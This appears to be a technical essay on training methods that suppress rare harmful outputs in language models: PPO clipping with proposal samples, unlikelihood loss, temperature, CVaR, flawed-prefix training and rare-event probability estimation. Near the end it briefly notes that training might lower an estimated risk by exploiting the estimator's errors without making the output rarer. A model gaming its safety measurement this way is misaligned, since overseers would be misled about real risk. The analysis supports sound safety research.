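If a sequence has six tokens with probability 0.1 each, ordinary sampling of 512 completions has a 0.05% chance of producing it. If the program instead pauses after every token and gives half of its 512 places to answers that are still on the path, about 26 answers complete the sequence (own arithmetic). But the program must be able to recognize which unfinished answers are on the path. The method also doesn't help with a single token of probability 10⁻⁶ unless earlier text can make that token more likely.

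*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) instead searches by making random changes to whole texts, guided by a score. In tests by Yang and colleagues, this method never reached events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. They attribute this to its small local changes, which don't easily reach isolated groups of texts.

### How clipping blocks samples from a proposal

Drawing harmful completions from a proposal causes a conflict with clipping. Suppose that the proposal gives a harmful token a probability of 0.5 and the policy gives it 10⁻⁶. PPO divides the current policy's probability by that of the distribution that generated the sample:

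```
r  =  10⁻⁶ / 0.5  =  0.000002
```

The advantage is negative and the ratio is far below the floor of 0.8, so PPO removes the token's gradient before the first step. This becomes more certain as the proposal gets better at producing rare tokens.

Other tokens in the completion can keep their gradients. If one unlikely gateway token leads to 99 ordinary words, the policy and the proposal may assign those words similar probabilities. The ratios for those words are then near one, so PPO lowers their probabilities but doesn't penalize the gateway token. Making the later words less likely often only shifts probability to paraphrases, so the update mostly penalizes the wrong tokens (own derivation).

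Removing the clip doesn't solve the problem, because the ratio also multiplies the gradient and would shrink the gateway token's gradient to two millionths of its normal strength. The ratio is an importance weight, so it restores the original objective, in which the rare output hardly matters. DPPO, which limits how much probability moves, would also block the gradient, because the token's two probabilities differ by almost 0.5, well above DPPO's usual limit of 0.2 (own arithmetic).

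The training program can avoid the conflict by calculating the old probability with the policy instead of the proposal. The ratio then starts at one, as it would if the policy had generated the completion. If every update contained a harmful completion and lowered the ratio to the clipping floor, reducing the probability of harmful output from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ would take 31 updates instead of 7.8 million. Clipping would then be the main limit, and a larger suppression factor would directly reduce the number of updates.

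RePULSe avoids the conflict differently, by penalizing harmful completions with the plain gradient of the log-probability, which contains no ratio. PPO could still handle the ordinary reward term, because the completions for that term come from the policy.

Oversampling prompts doesn't cause this problem either, since the policy still writes every answer. Weighted ensemble sampling also avoids it, because the policy writes each token and the program only chooses which unfinished answers to continue. But a developer who used the ensemble's answers for suppression would have to drop their tiny weights, as with oversampled prompts.

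### Log-likelihood and unlikelihood penalties

The plain log-probability penalty lowers a sampled token's logit by nearly the same amount whether its probability is 10⁻² or 10⁻⁸. Each step therefore removes about the same fraction of a rare token's probability. The penalty has no cutoff, so it keeps changing shared parameters even after the output has become extremely unlikely.

The *unlikelihood* loss is −log(1 − π), where π is the probability of the unwanted token. Zhao and colleagues point out that its gradient equals that of the log-probability penalty multiplied by

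```
π / (1 − π)
```

The unlikelihood push is nine times as strong as the plain penalty when an output's probability is 0.9, but a million times weaker when the probability is 10⁻⁶. Zhao and colleagues expect the unlikelihood push to work well early in training but poorly on outputs that are already rare, although they did not test this.

The calculation for the two-output softmax supports their expectation. The push weakens as p falls, so p declines as 1/(2ηt), where t is the number of updates. The slow decline therefore returns even if every update includes the harmful output. With η = 0.4, lowering p from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ takes 1.25 billion such updates (own arithmetic).

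Unlikelihood also acts mostly on the wrong part of a long completion. If the gateway token has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and a later word has 0.9, the gradient on the later word's logit is 900,000 times as large (own arithmetic). One advantage of the loss is that it nearly stops changing the model once the unwanted token is rare.

### Higher sampling temperature

Sampling at a higher temperature makes rare tokens more common without training a second model, but it makes nonsense more common as well as harmful outputs.

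Suppose each position has one sensible token with nearly all the probability and 50,000 nonsense tokens with probability 10⁻⁸ each. The first position also has a harmful token with probability 10⁻⁶, which must be followed by 99 sensible tokens to form a complete harmful answer. The table shows how temperature affects the chance of sampling that answer (own arithmetic).

| Temperature | Harmful first token | Next 99 tokens all sensible | Complete harmful answer |
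| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 95% | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1.2 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 35% | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.5 | 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁹ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 2 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷⁷ | 10⁻⁸¹ |

Sampling at a temperature of 1.2 makes the harmful answer less than four times as common as in ordinary sampling, and higher temperatures make it practically impossible. Keeping only the 20 most probable tokens removes most nonsense. With this truncation, a temperature of 2 would make the complete harmful answer almost 900 times as common as in ordinary sampling. But if 20 other tokens are more probable than the harmful one, truncation removes it (own arithmetic).

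Clipping can also interfere here. Suppose a harmful token is sampled with probability 10⁻³ at the higher temperature, but the policy gives it 10⁻⁶ at temperature one. If training divides the second figure by the first, the ratio is 0.001. To avoid this, the training program again has to calculate the old probability at temperature one.

### Tail-risk objectives

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average reward over a chosen worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 0.01%. Training on CVaR therefore ignores differences among good answers. If the share is 0.01% and the harmful output is rarer than that, its weight in the gradient is about 10,000 times as large as in training on the average reward of all outcomes.

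This increases the effect of each harmful sample but doesn't make such samples more common. At p = 10⁻⁶, only about one in 2,000 batches of 512 contains a harmful completion. Even a completion from the worst 0.01% would appear in only about one batch in 20 (own arithmetic), so the program would usually penalize an ordinary answer that happened to score lowest. Zhao and colleagues call this waste of samples a central problem with CVaR training.

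The larger weight is also fixed, so if p falls tenfold, the harmful output's contribution to the average gradient falls tenfold too, and p still declines in inverse proportion to the number of updates. RePULSe's penalty avoids this because it grows as the output becomes rarer. In the experiments on the larger models, RePULSe also achieved a better balance than fixed changes to the reward that exaggerated low scores.

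### Starting from a flawed prefix

A developer who knows how harmful answers begin can supply that beginning and let the policy write the rest. If a harmful answer needs a gateway token of probability g, and the model then continues to harm with probability c, the total is

```
p  =  g · c
```

With g = 10⁻⁶ and c close to one, ordinary training almost never samples the harm, but training on completions that start after the gateway samples it nearly every time. At the clipping floor, about 35 batches of 512 such completions reduce c to 0.001, and therefore p to 10⁻⁹ (own arithmetic).

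Training a model to continue safely from a supplied bad beginning teaches it to recover from that beginning but doesn't make the beginning less likely. This works when the model can still change course, for example by stopping an explanation before giving the dangerous part, but not when the supplied text is itself the harmful act, such as a command that deletes a database. It also covers only known beginnings, unless the model learns to recover from others too.

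The program must leave the supplied tokens out of the policy gradient. A successful recovery has a positive advantage, and applying it to the whole text would make the flawed beginning more probable. A negative advantage wouldn't reliably suppress the beginning, because if training treats the gateway token as generated with probability one, its ratio is 10⁻⁶ and clipping removes its gradient, as it does when sampling from a proposal (own derivation).

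### Estimates that need no harmful example

All the methods so far need at least the beginning of a harmful completion. Wu and Hilton study whether a developer can estimate the probability of an output without finding an example of it. Their small models always choose the most probable next token, so the randomness comes from the inputs. They try to estimate how often a random input makes the model choose a particular token.

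They selected tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and allowed each method 2¹⁶, or 65,536, runs of the model. Random sampling would almost never find an example within this budget. They compared four methods:

- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) makes input tokens more common if they raise the target token's logit, treating each input position separately.
- Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through whole inputs and favours those with a high target logit, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter together.
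- Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) records the model's final internal activations on n random inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part to make n² artificial samples.
- Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit, and extrapolates to the point where the gap closes.

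Both importance sampling methods were more accurate than QLD, and QLD was more accurate than GLD, which was only slightly more accurate than guessing the same value every time. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. QLD and GLD don't require finding an input that produces the target. QLD can turn 2¹⁶ real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, enough in principle to measure a probability of 10⁻⁹.

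Wu and Hilton still consider methods like QLD promising because importance sampling depends on a successful search. Their example is a model that scrambles its input into a number, the input's SHA-256 hash. SHA-256 is designed so that no feasible search can find an input that gives a chosen hash. But treating the output as random gives a good estimate of that hash's probability, 2⁻²⁵⁶.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports problems with both kinds of method in the same setting. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no examples and returned zero. QLD tended to overestimate, because two uncorrelated parts of the activations aren't necessarily independent. Parulekar and Liu also criticize the earlier comparison for adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer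 wouldn't know.

Their own method, GA-AMLS, breaks a rare event into more common steps. It samples internal activations from a fitted distribution, keeps those closest to producing the target token, and generates new samples around them. If a tenth of the samples passed in each of nine rounds, the estimated probability would be 10⁻⁹ (my calculation). The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the fitted distribution matches the model's real activations.

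When overestimates and underestimates were weighted about equally, GA-AMLS beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were weighted much more heavily, QLD could do better because it tends to overestimate. That bias may be useful for catastrophic outputs, since an underestimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

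Wu and Hilton also suggest using the estimate as a training objective. If it is differentiable, gradient descent can lower the estimated probability. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, because it means finding inputs that produce the harmful output and training on them. With a method like QLD, it could reduce the probability of an output that no search had found. They did not test this, and training might lower the estimate by exploiting its errors, without making the output rarer.

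For a single known token, a much simpler estimate is available. Yang and colleagues use it to check their results, in a setting where the prompt is fixed and the model samples its output. Instead of waiting for the token v to appear, they add up its probability at each position of ordinary completions:

```
estimate of p  =  average over completions of  Σ_t π(v | s_t)
```

The sum includes a position only if v has not appeared before it. The sum's expected value equals the probability that v appears anywhere in the completion. For the rarest events reported, the standard error was about 1% of the estimate. Random sampling would need about 10¹¹ completions to get the standard error down to even 10% of the estimate for an event with probability 10⁻⁹.

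A developer could train the policy to lower the logarithm of this estimate. Every batch would then provide a gradient, even if it didn't contain the token, and the loss would have no ratio to clip. In the two-output softmax, log p would again fall at a steady rate (own derivation). This method would suit a gateway token that the model never needs. If the token is also useful elsewhere, as the word "delete" is, the penalty would suppress its harmless uses too. The token might also be likely only after rare earlier text that ordinary completions would almost never include.

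Wu and Hilton note that a simple filter could remove a single forbidden token, but that the behaviours of real concern probably involve long outputs or actions in the outside world. They suggest defining such an event by how a second model classifies the whole output, for example as a program that contains bugs. This makes the event precise enough for its probability to be estimated, but that probability is no longer a sum of next-token probabilities.
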